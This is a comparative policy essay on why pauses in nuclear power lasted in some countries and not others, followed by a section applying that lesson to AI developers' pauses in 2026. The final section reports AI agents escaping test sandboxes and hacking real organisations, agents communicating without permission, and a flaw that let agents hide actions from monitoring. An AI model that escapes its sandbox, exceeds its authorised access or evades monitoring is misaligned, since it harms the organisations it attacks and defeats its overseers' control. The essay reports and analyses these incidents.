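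On this theory, protesters in an open system work through hearings, parties and elections, while those in a closed one turn to demonstrations and site occupations. If the state is weak, they can delay a project even without persuading anyone in power. Kitschelt's figures fit the theory. For one group of plants caught up in the controversy, he calculated that the average delay by 1984 was 86 months in the United States and 56 in West Germany, but only 26 in Sweden and 16 in France. Delay mattered more than legal victory, as he found no case in which an American or West German appeals court had permanently revoked a reactor's licence.

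However, the theory has four categories for only four countries, so it could hardly have failed to fit. Researchers also disagree about how to classify the countries. Kriesi, in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, builds on Kitschelt's work but treats Germany as fairly open, because its states and courts give outsiders access. He also doubts that openness and strength vary separately, since federalism, independent courts and referendums let protesters in and also make it harder for a government to act. Kitschelt and Kriesi still both place France at the closed and strong end.

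A rival explanation is that France needed reactors because it had little fuel of its own. That surely helps explain why Messmer wanted so many. It explains less well why nobody stopped him, because Denmark depended even more on imported energy and built no nuclear power plants.

### Why reactions to Chernobyl did not follow the fallout

Chernobyl frightened people in many countries at once, which makes it possible to compare their responses. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995) counted the anti-nuclear protests reported by one national newspaper in each of four countries: West Germany, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Protest surged in West Germany after the accident. The number of protests in France rose slightly, but the number of participants barely grew. Switzerland had a few large demonstrations, and the Netherlands had no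 increase.

The average radiation dose does not explain these differences well. It was highest in countries such as Austria, Finland and Italy, intermediate in Germany and Switzerland, and fairly small in France and the Netherlands. The French were somewhat less exposed than the Germans, which weakens the comparison. But Koopmans and Duyvendak point out that nobody knew the averages in the first weeks, when a change in the weather could move the fallout, and that instruments in some parts of France recorded up to 400 times the normal radiation level. At the Rhine bridge between Kehl and Strasbourg, German officials kept children off the grass and farmers left their lettuces in the ground, while French officials declared very similar lettuces harmless.

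Koopmans and Duyvendak explain the surge in German protest after Chernobyl partly by the large campaign already under way against a reprocessing plant in Bavaria. German states could also contradict the federal government's reassurances by closing playgrounds and banning fresh vegetables. In France, the authorities maintained that the radioactive cloud had stopped at the border, and no major party disputed this. Dutch ministers, facing an election, postponed their decision on two new plants, so protesters had no imminent project to oppose.

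Koopmans and Duyvendak then compared public opinion with what each country had built. In the table below, net opposition is the percentage of people who found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable minus the percentage who found it worthwhile. The Swiss figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990, not surveys.

| Country | Net opposition, 1978 | Net opposition, 1987 | Nuclear share of electricity planned in 1974 | Actual share, 1988 |
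|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | +12 | +6 | 50% | 66% |
| France | +2 | −3 | 68% | 70% |
| Switzerland | −2 | +10 | 44% | 37% |
| West Germany | +11 | +19 | 47% | 34% |
| United Kingdom | −32 | +1 | 43% | 19% |
| Netherlands | +26 | +27 | 43% | 5% |
| Italy | −24 | +46 | 43% | 0% |
| Denmark | −3 | +49 | 23% | 0% |

In 1978 the French and Belgians were more opposed to nuclear power than the Italians and Danes, yet France and Belgium exceeded their plans for it while Italy and Denmark ended up with none. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that opinion mostly followed events. People took a halt won by protesters as proof that reactors were a problem, but came to accept reactors where the protests failed.

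This is plausible but hard to prove with eight countries and two dates. Chernobyl happened between the surveys, and Italy was holding a referendum campaign in 1987. Britain's programme shrank mainly because of trouble within the industry. The planned and actual figures are also shares of total electricity, so slower growth in demand could raise them without any extra reactors. The figures do rule out the idea that countries stopped building because their people were more afraid to begin with. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a later comparative chapter, similarly argues that neither critical public opinion nor sizeable protest is enough to change policy.

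### The French target of 2015

Fukushima had a delayed effect on France, through an election pact. In November 2011 the Socialists agreed with the Greens to reduce nuclear power's share of electricity, and François Hollande won the presidency the following May. An August 2015 law set a target to cut the share from about 75 percent to 50 percent by 2025 and capped nuclear capacity at its existing level. Meeting the target would have meant closing perhaps twenty reactors.

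Only two reactors closed, both at Fessenheim in 2020. In 2017 the next government said it could not meet the deadline without burning more fossil fuel, and a 2019 law moved the deadline to 2035. In February 2022, two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, President Emmanuel Macron announced plans for six new reactors. Parliament removed both the target and the cap in June 2023.

Even with a strong state, France has not built its new reactors cheaply or quickly. EDF began none between 1991 and 2007 because it already had so many, not because of an accident. The reactor it then started at Flamanville first supplied electricity in December 2024, twelve years late. France, like the United States, had lost some of its expertise, even though its existing reactors had kept running.

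### The Soviet Union: the same accident under two kinds of politics

The Soviet government continued its nuclear power program after the Chernobyl accident. It restarted two of the plant's three surviving reactors before the end of 1986 and the third in December 1987. It also opened new reactors in Russia, Ukraine and Lithuania.

In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded in the Urals and contaminated a large area. Soviet authorities did not admit it for about thirty years, and no public campaign followed. This suggests that Chernobyl might also have caused little public reaction if officials had kept it quiet. Koopmans and Duyvendak think an accident like Chernobyl would have caused little political trouble before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Even in 1986, the Soviet press reported the Chernobyl accident only after Western journalists had.

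Gorbachev's policy of glasnost, or openness, then allowed citizens to organise and newspapers to criticise officials. In early 1988 the government abandoned a plant near Krasnodar, in southern Russia, after local opposition. It gave up a nearly finished plant in Crimea in 1989, and by 1990 work had also stopped at Rostov and in Tatarstan and Bashkiria. Competitive elections in 1989 and 1990 gave local politicians a reason to side with the protesters. In August 1990 Ukraine's parliament declared a moratorium on new reactors. Armenia's only nuclear plant, Metsamor, closed in early 1989, a few months after an earthquake killed about 25,000 people in the republic.

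This sequence is better evidence for the importance of political openness than Kitschelt's comparison, because it concerns a single country. The Soviet Union's reactors and its need for electricity changed little between the accident in 1986 and 1989. The main change was that people could find out what had happened and object to it. But in Lithuania, Armenia and Ukraine, some of them were also objecting to rule from Moscow, which nuclear plants symbolized, and campaigning against a plant was a fairly safe way to demand independence.

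Economic collapse explains the length of the halt better than its start. Protesters had stopped the Krasnodar and Crimea plants before the Soviet economy began to shrink sharply. But Russia's electricity consumption then fell by about a quarter between 1990 and 1998, and the state had little money to finish plants, so many of the halted projects would have stalled in the 1990s even without protests. Fear stopped those projects two or three years earlier, and it prevented the completion of any plants the Soviet Union would otherwise have finished before it broke up.

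Governments reversed much of this restraint when they needed electricity. Ukraine lifted its moratorium in 1993. Armenia restarted one of Metsamor's two reactors in 1995, after several winters of severe power shortages. Russia opened the first reactor at Rostov in 2001 and began building new designs later that decade. By then its economy was growing and its politics were becoming less open again, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the revival.

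### Ignalina: a closure that voters did not choose

Lithuania's Ignalina plant had two large reactors of the same basic type as Chernobyl's. In September 1988 thousands of Lithuanians joined hands around it, and the Soviet authorities soon gave up work on a third reactor. After independence, however, the plant became valuable because its electricity did not depend on Russian oil and gas. Even before independence it produced far more than Lithuania needed, and in 1989 the country exported 42 percent of its electricity.

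The European Union made closing the plant a condition of membership. Lithuania shut the first reactor at the end of 2004 and the second at the end of 2009, and the EU helped pay for dismantling them. In October 2008 the government asked voters whether to keep the second reactor running until a replacement was ready. Of those who cast a valid vote, 91 percent said yes, but turnout was 48.4 percent, below the 50 percent required for the result to count. Yes voters made up about 43 percent of the electorate. Even if the result had been valid, the accession treaty would still have required Lithuania to close the reactor.

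The fear that closed Ignalina was mostly felt in other countries, whose governments controlled entry to the European Union, which Lithuanians wanted more than the reactors. Russia had no such reason to close its reactors of the same type and still runs some of them. Lithuanians' support for Ignalina did not extend to nuclear power in general. In October 2012, after Fukushima, 63 percent of voters in an advisory referendum rejected a new plant. Lithuanians had wanted to keep a reactor that was already built and cheap to run, but they did not want to pay for another.

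### China: nineteen months without approvals

On 16 March 2011, five days after the Fukushima accident began, China's cabinet, the State Council, suspended approvals of new nuclear plants and ordered safety inspections of every plant in operation or under construction. China then had 13 working reactors and more than 25 under construction. Builders continued work on most of those under construction, so the suspension mainly affected reactors that were still being planned.

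Inspectors spent about nine months on the review and found weaknesses in flood protection and in plans for severe accidents. In October 2012 the State Council resumed approvals, but said it would allow only a few reactors before the end of 2015, all on the coast. New plants would also have to meet stricter safety standards. Before the accident, officials had talked of 70 gigawatts or more of nuclear capacity by 2020. The government now aimed for 58, and China reached about 50.

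China's next pause was longer and did not follow an accident. The government approved no new commercial reactors from 2016 to 2018, when the country had more power stations than it needed and construction of the first reactors of a new American design was years behind schedule. Approvals resumed in 2019, and the government has approved about ten reactors a year since 2022. In 2026 China had more than thirty reactors under construction, roughly half of all those being built worldwide. Some Chinese counts are higher because they include approved reactors for which builders have not yet poured the first concrete.

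China resembled France in the 1970s in several ways. State companies built the reactors, no court or local vote could stop the national programme, and no opposition party could campaign against it. But China's electricity consumption also roughly doubled between 2011 and 2024. A more open country with demand growing that fast might have kept building too, so we can't tell from China's record how much its closed politics mattered.

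The hold on inland plants has lasted much longer than the pause in approvals. Before Fukushima, companies were preparing sites at Taohuajiang in Hunan, Xianning in Hubei and Pengze in Jiangxi, all in the Yangtze basin. Officials in Wangjiang, a county across the river from Pengze, joined retired colleagues in opposing the Pengze plant. An accident inland could contaminate the drinking water of very large numbers of people downstream, and a drought could leave a plant short of cooling water. Fifteen years after Fukushima, the government has still not approved any of the three plants for construction.

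This is probably fear-driven restraint, at least in part, since the companies had already spent heavily on the sites. It has also been fairly easy to maintain, because the government could move new reactors to the coast, where electricity demand is high and seawater is plentiful, without shrinking its programme. Local protest has had some effect in China when moving a project was similarly easy. In July 2013 the southern city of Jiangmen cancelled a uranium-processing plant a day after residents marched against it, but the reactors that would have used the fuel went ahead.

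### South Korea: a phase-out that lasted one presidency

South Korea once hoped to get about 60 percent of its electricity from reactors, according to AI Impacts, but the share stalled at around 30 percent after Fukushima and a 2013 scandal over counterfeit parts. Moon Jae-in, who won the presidency in May 2017, promised to build no more reactors and to close the existing ones as their licences expired. He suspended work on two partly built reactors and let a panel of 471 citizens decide whether to finish them. About 60 percent voted to do so, and he accepted the result.

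Yoon Suk-yeol campaigned against the phase-out and won the March 2022 presidential election by less than one percentage point. He revived two reactors that Moon had shelved. Moon had put the phase-out in government energy plans but not in law, so Yoon could reverse it even though his opponents controlled parliament.

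## Which conditions made restraint last

South Korea abandoned its phase-out under the next president, while Italy has had no working reactor since 1990. Each country's history has only one outcome, so it is hard to tell which details mattered. Several researchers have instead analyzed many countries together to estimate how much each accident changed reactor construction.

### What the statistics find

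Fewer reactors were being started worldwide even before Three Mile Island. Construction starts had already fallen significantly by 1977, two years before the accident, according to *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013). They fell steeply again in most countries after Chernobyl. The number of reactors under construction had fallen to 120 by 1987, according to *The Nuclear Renaissance and International Security* (Stulberg and Fuhrmann, 2013). The world had 363 working reactors in 1985 and only 441 at the end of 2010.

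Zsuzsanna Csereklyei, an economist in Vienna, tried to separate the effect of the accidents from other causes. She collected data on the nuclear capacity that 31 countries began building each year from 1965 to 2009. Her model predicts each country's new capacity from the capacity it began building the year before, its energy use, and whether an accident was still having an effect. She included Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and a 1969 accident at Lucens, an experimental Swiss reactor. Nobody knows how long an accident influences a government, so she tried every combination of durations, which took 30,504 regressions for each country, and kept the one that fitted best. She then pooled the data from all the countries.

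In the pooled results, Three Mile Island had no measurable effect (a coefficient of −0.02) and Chernobyl had a large one (−0.82). Csereklyei takes the second figure to mean that countries would have begun 82 percent more capacity without Chernobyl, but in a logarithmic model it implies a fall of about 56 percent. Any percentage is misleading, though, because in at least half of the cases a country began no new capacity that year. To handle these zeros, she added one megawatt to every figure. On that scale, the difference between starting a 1,000-megawatt reactor and starting none is 6.9, so a fall of 0.82 is roughly one lost reactor every eight years in each affected country. Allowing for a steady worldwide decline over time reduces the Chernobyl estimate by a third.

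Csereklyei's results for single countries are much less reliable. Few people outside Switzerland noticed the Lucens accident, yet her method shows it holding back reactor construction in China until 2004 and in Russia until 2005. She calls such results highly questionable. The method also attributes the lack of new German reactors after 1986 to Chernobyl, though construction of the last ones had begun in 1982. It shows a similar effect in France, which by then had almost all the reactors it could use. For the United States, the Three Mile Island effect covers every year from 1979 to 2009, so it probably includes much of the effect of the earlier collapse in orders. She also had to leave out plants abandoned after Three Mile Island, and her energy data for Russia and Ukraine begin only in 1985.

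*Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (Csereklyei, 2014), the published version, concludes that Chernobyl's effect wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years. The thirty-year figure cannot come from her data, which end 23 years after the accident. She found that a significant effect had ended in three countries, China, India and South Korea, after lasting between nine and nineteen years. Distance from Chernobyl made no visible difference to how long the effect lasted.

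Fuhrmann (2012), in *Splitting Atoms*, studied which of 129 countries built reactors between 1965 and 2000. Countries mostly built them to meet growing demand and secure their energy supply, and he found no evidence that they did so to help a weapons programme. Major accidents made building much less likely, especially in democracies and in countries that had not invested in nuclear power before. He found this effect for both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The two studies may disagree about Three Mile Island because Csereklyei looked only at countries with nuclear programmes, while most of Fuhrmann's had none. Countries building their first reactors might have become rare even without an accident, though. IIIEE, an institute at Lund University in Sweden, argues that by the 1990s nuclear power had already reached all the large, rich and growing markets.

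*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), seems to support Fuhrmann on democracies. After Chernobyl, the average democracy with reactors added about one fewer a year than its earlier trend implied, compared with 0.3 fewer elsewhere. But the paper counts working reactors, and most of those that opened in the late 1980s had been under construction for years. Construction starts had been falling since 1977, so growth in working reactors would have slowed at about that time even without Chernobyl. Democracies also had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985, so their growth could fall the most.

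### Seven conditions and eleven countries

Together, these studies make it likely that Chernobyl reduced reactor construction in many countries, but they do little to explain why restraint lasted in only some of them. The table below compares eleven countries on seven conditions that might explain the difference. The ratings are rough judgements made with knowledge of how each case turned out.

| Country | Someone could refuse a plant | Bearable substitutes | Already losing orders or money | Organised opposition beforehand | Open politics | Lock-in | Little loss from stopping alone | Outcome by November 2026 |
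|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ban still in force |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All reactors closed |
| Italy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No reactors, but a law to prepare for new ones |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Very few new reactors, most old ones kept |
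| Japan | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | 15 of 54 reactors restarted |
| Taiwan | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | All reactors closed, restart under review |
| Belgium | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Phase-out repealed |
| Sweden | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Phase-out reversed |
| South Korea | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Phase-out reversed |
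| France | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Kept building, later target repealed |
| China | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Building resumed, inland plants on hold |

### Sites, substitutes and markets

A reactor stays in one place and takes years to build, so opponents have a fixed target and time to act before it opens. In the early 1960s, local protest stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, and AI Impacts traces some of America's national anti-nuclear organisations to similar local fights. Japan is the best example of what refusal can achieve without a phase-out law, because governors and judges there kept reactors shut after the regulator had approved them. Seabrook is a counterexample, because the reactor opened even though Massachusetts refused to plan an evacuation. Refusal also works on only one plant at a time, and China responded to the trouble over its inland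 sites by building on the coast.

Restraint is also easier if the country has another source of electricity that voters will accept. That source can still be harmful, as coal smoke in Germany and Tennessee showed. Italy fits best, because its few reactors supplied little electricity and France had plenty to sell. Armenia had no such alternative and restarted a reactor after several winters of shortages. Lithuania is the exception, because it had good reason to keep its Ignalina plant but gave it up to join the European Union.

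Companies and workers that supply alternatives to nuclear power gain when reactors close. Makarin and colleagues examined about 37,000 decisions by members of the US Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Members who received more money from fossil-fuel companies were less likely to vote for nuclear power after Chernobyl, but not before. British members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions also became more likely to speak against nuclear power. An earlier version of the research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that nuclear growth in democracies slowed more where fossil-fuel reserves were large.

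None of this can explain why American orders collapsed more than a decade before Chernobyl, but lobbying may have made a recovery less likely. Cheap gas may have mattered more. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Why Some Nations Choose Nuclear Power* attributes the failure of a later American revival to both gas and Fukushima.

The United States is also the best case for the idea that restraint lasts when a technology is already losing orders or money. Few utilities still wanted reactors by 1979, so few had a reason to fight for them. But the more of a halt this condition explains, the less of it is due to fear. Germany counts against the idea, because it later closed its reactors even though they were valuable enough in 2010 that their owners accepted a new tax in return for more years of operation.

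### Opposition and access to power

Germany is the strongest case for organising before an accident, since its anti-nuclear movement had spent decades building up experts, a party and a plan for closing the reactors. In *What Can Politics Learn from Management Decisions?*, Follert, Gleißner and Möst (2021) quote Merkel's own Ethics Commission as accepting that Fukushima had changed how people saw the risk, but not the risk itself. They think politicians exploit such changes to win votes, though they admit this is hard to test. If they are right, a prepared opposition matters because it gives politicians a policy to adopt while voters are still alarmed.

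France counts against this condition, because opponents of nuclear power there held large demonstrations before any of the three accidents and hardly slowed the programme. An accident can also create opposition where there was less before. *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) found that Swedish municipalities with more fallout from Chernobyl voted more for the Green Party, even after adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power. The party entered parliament in 1988, but other parties dropped the planned early reactor closures in 1991.

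Restraint is easier to start where outsiders can influence the political system, but that openness does little to make it last. The best evidence that openness helps restraint start comes from the Soviet Union, where protest stopped one plant after another once people could criticise the government. In South Korea, voters could end restraint as easily as they had started it, by replacing an opponent of nuclear power with a supporter. Sweden and Belgium also changed course after elections. China has delayed its inland plants for fifteen years without competitive elections or independent courts.

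### Lock-in and the cost of stopping alone

Germany is the best example of restraint becoming hard to reverse. A law passed years earlier closed its last reactors even though most people opposed the closure, and dismantling has made a return more expensive every year since. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law, which is evidence against relying on a law alone. A majority can repeal an ordinary law, but reversing a phase-out also means rebuilding any reactors that have been dismantled.

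Lock-in can also sustain nuclear power. Csereklyei found that countries that began building reactors in one year were more likely to do so the next. She suggests that trained staff, a suitable grid and the savings from building many plants make continuing easier. This explanation fits Fuhrmann's finding that accidents had more effect on countries without earlier investment, as well as the contrast between Sweden's twelve reactors and Austria's only plant, which was never used.

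The last condition is that a country loses little by stopping while others continue. Austria is the best example. It went without reactors while several of its neighbours ran them, and it did not fall behind in anything its voters cared much about. Stopping can cost more elsewhere. AI Impacts reports that Italy's pro-nuclear government of 2008 put the cost of giving up reactors at more than €50 billion, but that government was trying to justify building new ones.

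Germany seems to fit this condition, even though it gave up a large nuclear fleet while France kept its own. The highest published estimate of the cost, €8 billion a year, is less than 0.3 percent of the German economy, and most of it is the value placed on early deaths, not lost income. Japan's extra fuel cost 0.65 percent of its economic output, and its government went back to nuclear power. Taiwan changed course when it began to fear that a blockade could cut off its gas.

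Nuclear power is a poor test of how countries behave when stopping would let a rival overtake them. A country without reactors can buy electricity from a neighbour that has them. If Fuhrmann is right about weapons, going without reactors also rarely meant giving up a military advantage. No country in the table closed its reactors believing that this would give a rival decisive power over it.

### What starts restraint and what keeps it

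Organised opponents, someone with the power to refuse a plant, and politicians who needed votes all helped start restraint, but they are less useful for explaining where it lasted. Sweden and Taiwan had organised opponents and competitive elections, but so did the United States and Germany, where restraint lasted. The clearest difference is that Austria, Germany, Italy and the United States could get electricity in other ways at a price they were willing to pay, while Sweden, Belgium and South Korea would have had to replace from about 30 percent to more than half of their supply.

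Public fear seldom lasted long enough to sustain restraint by itself. Polls in the United States, Germany and Japan moved back towards nuclear power within about fifteen years of Fukushima. For restraint to continue after that, fear had to have produced something more durable, such as a constitutional ban, a demolished plant or an industry that had lost the skills to build reactors. Otherwise, restraint lasted only where nobody wanted to build reactors anyway. Japan falls in between, because its restraint outlasted the worst of the fear but its plants could still restart.

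A slow phase-out is risky for its supporters, as the distant deadlines in Sweden and Belgium showed. Germany moved faster after 2011, and only three of its reactors were still under debate when the gas crisis came.

### Building stopped, but research mostly continued

Countries restricted building and running nuclear power plants, but seldom restricted studying them. Austria's 1978 ban covers using fission to generate electricity. More than thirty years later, the Technical University of Vienna was still teaching nuclear engineering, and Csereklyei based much of her account of the accidents on its lecture notes. Engineers in other countries developed reactors that can cool themselves without outside power, and others with a structure to catch a melted core, during decades when Western utilities ordered very few reactors.

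Germany came closest to abandoning a line of research when it gave up its fast breeder reactor and its plan to reprocess used fuel. Elsewhere, skills disappeared mainly because nobody was using them. The builders at Vogtle had no recent experience, though no law had ever stopped Americans from learning to build reactors. China, meanwhile, was building reactors to a new American design, so a halt in one country did little to remove the technology from the world.

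### Too few countries to be sure

Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, but the table has only eleven countries. Several conditions also tend to occur together. Countries with competitive elections usually have courts or local governments that can refuse a plant, and countries with good substitutes usually lose little by stopping.

Cost and opposition are hard to separate. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with more pro-environmental politics, while coal plants did not. Opposition may have raised the cost of nuclear plants, though the study describes its evidence as only suggestive. If it did, fear was part of the reason utilities gave up some plants because of cost.

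The countries also influenced one another. Danish anger helped close Sweden's Barsebäck plant, the European Union made Lithuania shut Ignalina, and French electricity exports made it easier for Italy to do without reactors. The same accidents and the same gas crisis also affected many countries at once. Several countries changing course together would therefore be weaker evidence than the same number of independent decisions.

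Some of the outcomes in the table may also change, especially in Taiwan, Belgium and Italy. Even Germany's exit, which looks the most final, was completed only in 2023. Sweden's parliament voted to allow new reactors thirty years after the country adopted its phase-out.

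## AI in 2026: disclosures of danger and the restraint that followed

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two American frontier AI developers, disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. None of these incidents injured anyone. As after Three Mile Island, the alarm was mostly about what might happen next time. By the end of November both companies had held back some of their work for a few weeks at a time. Voters in dozens of American communities had also restricted data centres, though mostly for other reasons.

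### What the developers disclosed

Both companies were testing how well their agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could attack computer systems. OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test environment and, from 11 to 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools for other developers. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai report in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that OpenAI realised its own system was responsible only after Hugging Face published an account of the attack on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. A spokeswoman said the article contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

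METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes how versions of its Claude model gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest case, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. That makes the incidents less alarming than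 what happened at OpenAI, although the models still broke into real organisations. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the most worrying reading of the Hugging Face attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September. He accepted that the economic damage was minimal, but feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, just as badly behaved, could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei runs a rival of OpenAI, and nobody can test his forecast safely. But he also pointed to less severe incidents at Anthropic, and did not present the problem as OpenAI's alone.

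### Pauses that lasted weeks

After the attack, employees of AI companies and other safety experts signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) describes it as a call for countries, by implication the United States and China, to coordinate the pace of development. The blogger thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes it as a more modest request to prepare for a slowdown that might become necessary. The letter was not binding, but the companies adopted "pacing" as their usual word for slowing down without stopping.

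The table lists what the two companies held back. In each case only the company itself could enforce the decision.

| Announced or reported in 2026 | What the developer held back | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI: one stage of training for its latest models | Two weeks | Some other research, under new controls |
| About 31 August | Anthropic: training of some unreleased models | Several weeks | Other AI work, and the release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
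| By 25 September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | At most 11 days | Rivals' work, including new models from Anthropic and Google |
| 28 September | OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Training of advanced models, from 1 October |
| 30 November | Anthropic: the first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | Work with models it had already trained |

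Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It resumed each kind of work once it had judged that work safe. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety concerns, though OpenAI said that the pause "did not halt all research".

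Anthropic said at first that it did not need to do the same because its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published on 19 August. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan (2026). In one of these incidents, a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a British government test. Anthropic had resumed most of the work by the time it disclosed the pause, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

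These pauses were closer to a plant shutting down for repairs than to a moratorium on new reactors. A developer whose test environment leaks has to fix it before using it again, even if the public never hears about the leak. Public reaction may therefore have caused very little of the few weeks of training lost to the incidents.

OpenAI's second pause followed another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, on the 20th according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. During the pause it blocked internet access, had teams of agents try to break out, and fixed the flaws they found. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported further weaknesses they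 had found earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI remained free to release it later or to release a successor instead.

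Companies released other new models before and after these pauses. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, according to AFP, although its chief scientist had said in August that the model met the company's threshold for critical cybersecurity risk. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei had called for slower progress. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with access restricted at first.

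### Amodei's plan and the White House accord

Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the Hugging Face attack. The other was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He had seen little point in the pause that some people wanted in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

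Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first, and by the end of November it had begun working with such evaluators. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

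The American government did not adopt the limits on speed that he wanted. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but does not limit how fast a company may develop AI. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier he had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

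At the end of November, Business Standard noted that the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California and New York require measures such as risk assessments, published safety plans and incident reports. None of these laws restricts how quickly AI models can improve themselves.

### Six weeks, from November to January

On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would delay its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Work due to begin in November would start in January at the earliest, and later if he was not satisfied with progress on safety. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

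Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on models much more capable than earlier ones. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he presented the company's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

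The disclosures probably contributed to the delay. Amodei said no security incident had prompted it, but his September essay named the Hugging Face attack as one of the two things that had convinced him to slow down. Commercial motives may also have played a part. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, in the largest offering on record, and a reputation for caution may help it with customers and regulators. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other news may have moved the price, but investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost much.

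Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It is less substantial relative to Anthropic's pace. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. If all improvement stopped for six weeks and continued at the new pace for the other 46 weeks of the year, Anthropic would still make about 77 percent more progress than in a full year at the old pace.

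OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and said these limits could rise as safety techniques improve. They wanted developers to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. They said the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that they did not know whether other companies followed comparable standards. They did not announce a new pause. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

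Some critics thought Anthropic should have gone much further. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

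Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks a slowdown by one country would not be enough. Amodei puts that lead at six to twelve months, which is no longer than the extra year or two he hoped for in September. By his figures, the United States would lose its lead if it took that much time, unless China also slowed down or fell further behind. He proposes talks with China and continued limits on exports of advanced chips.

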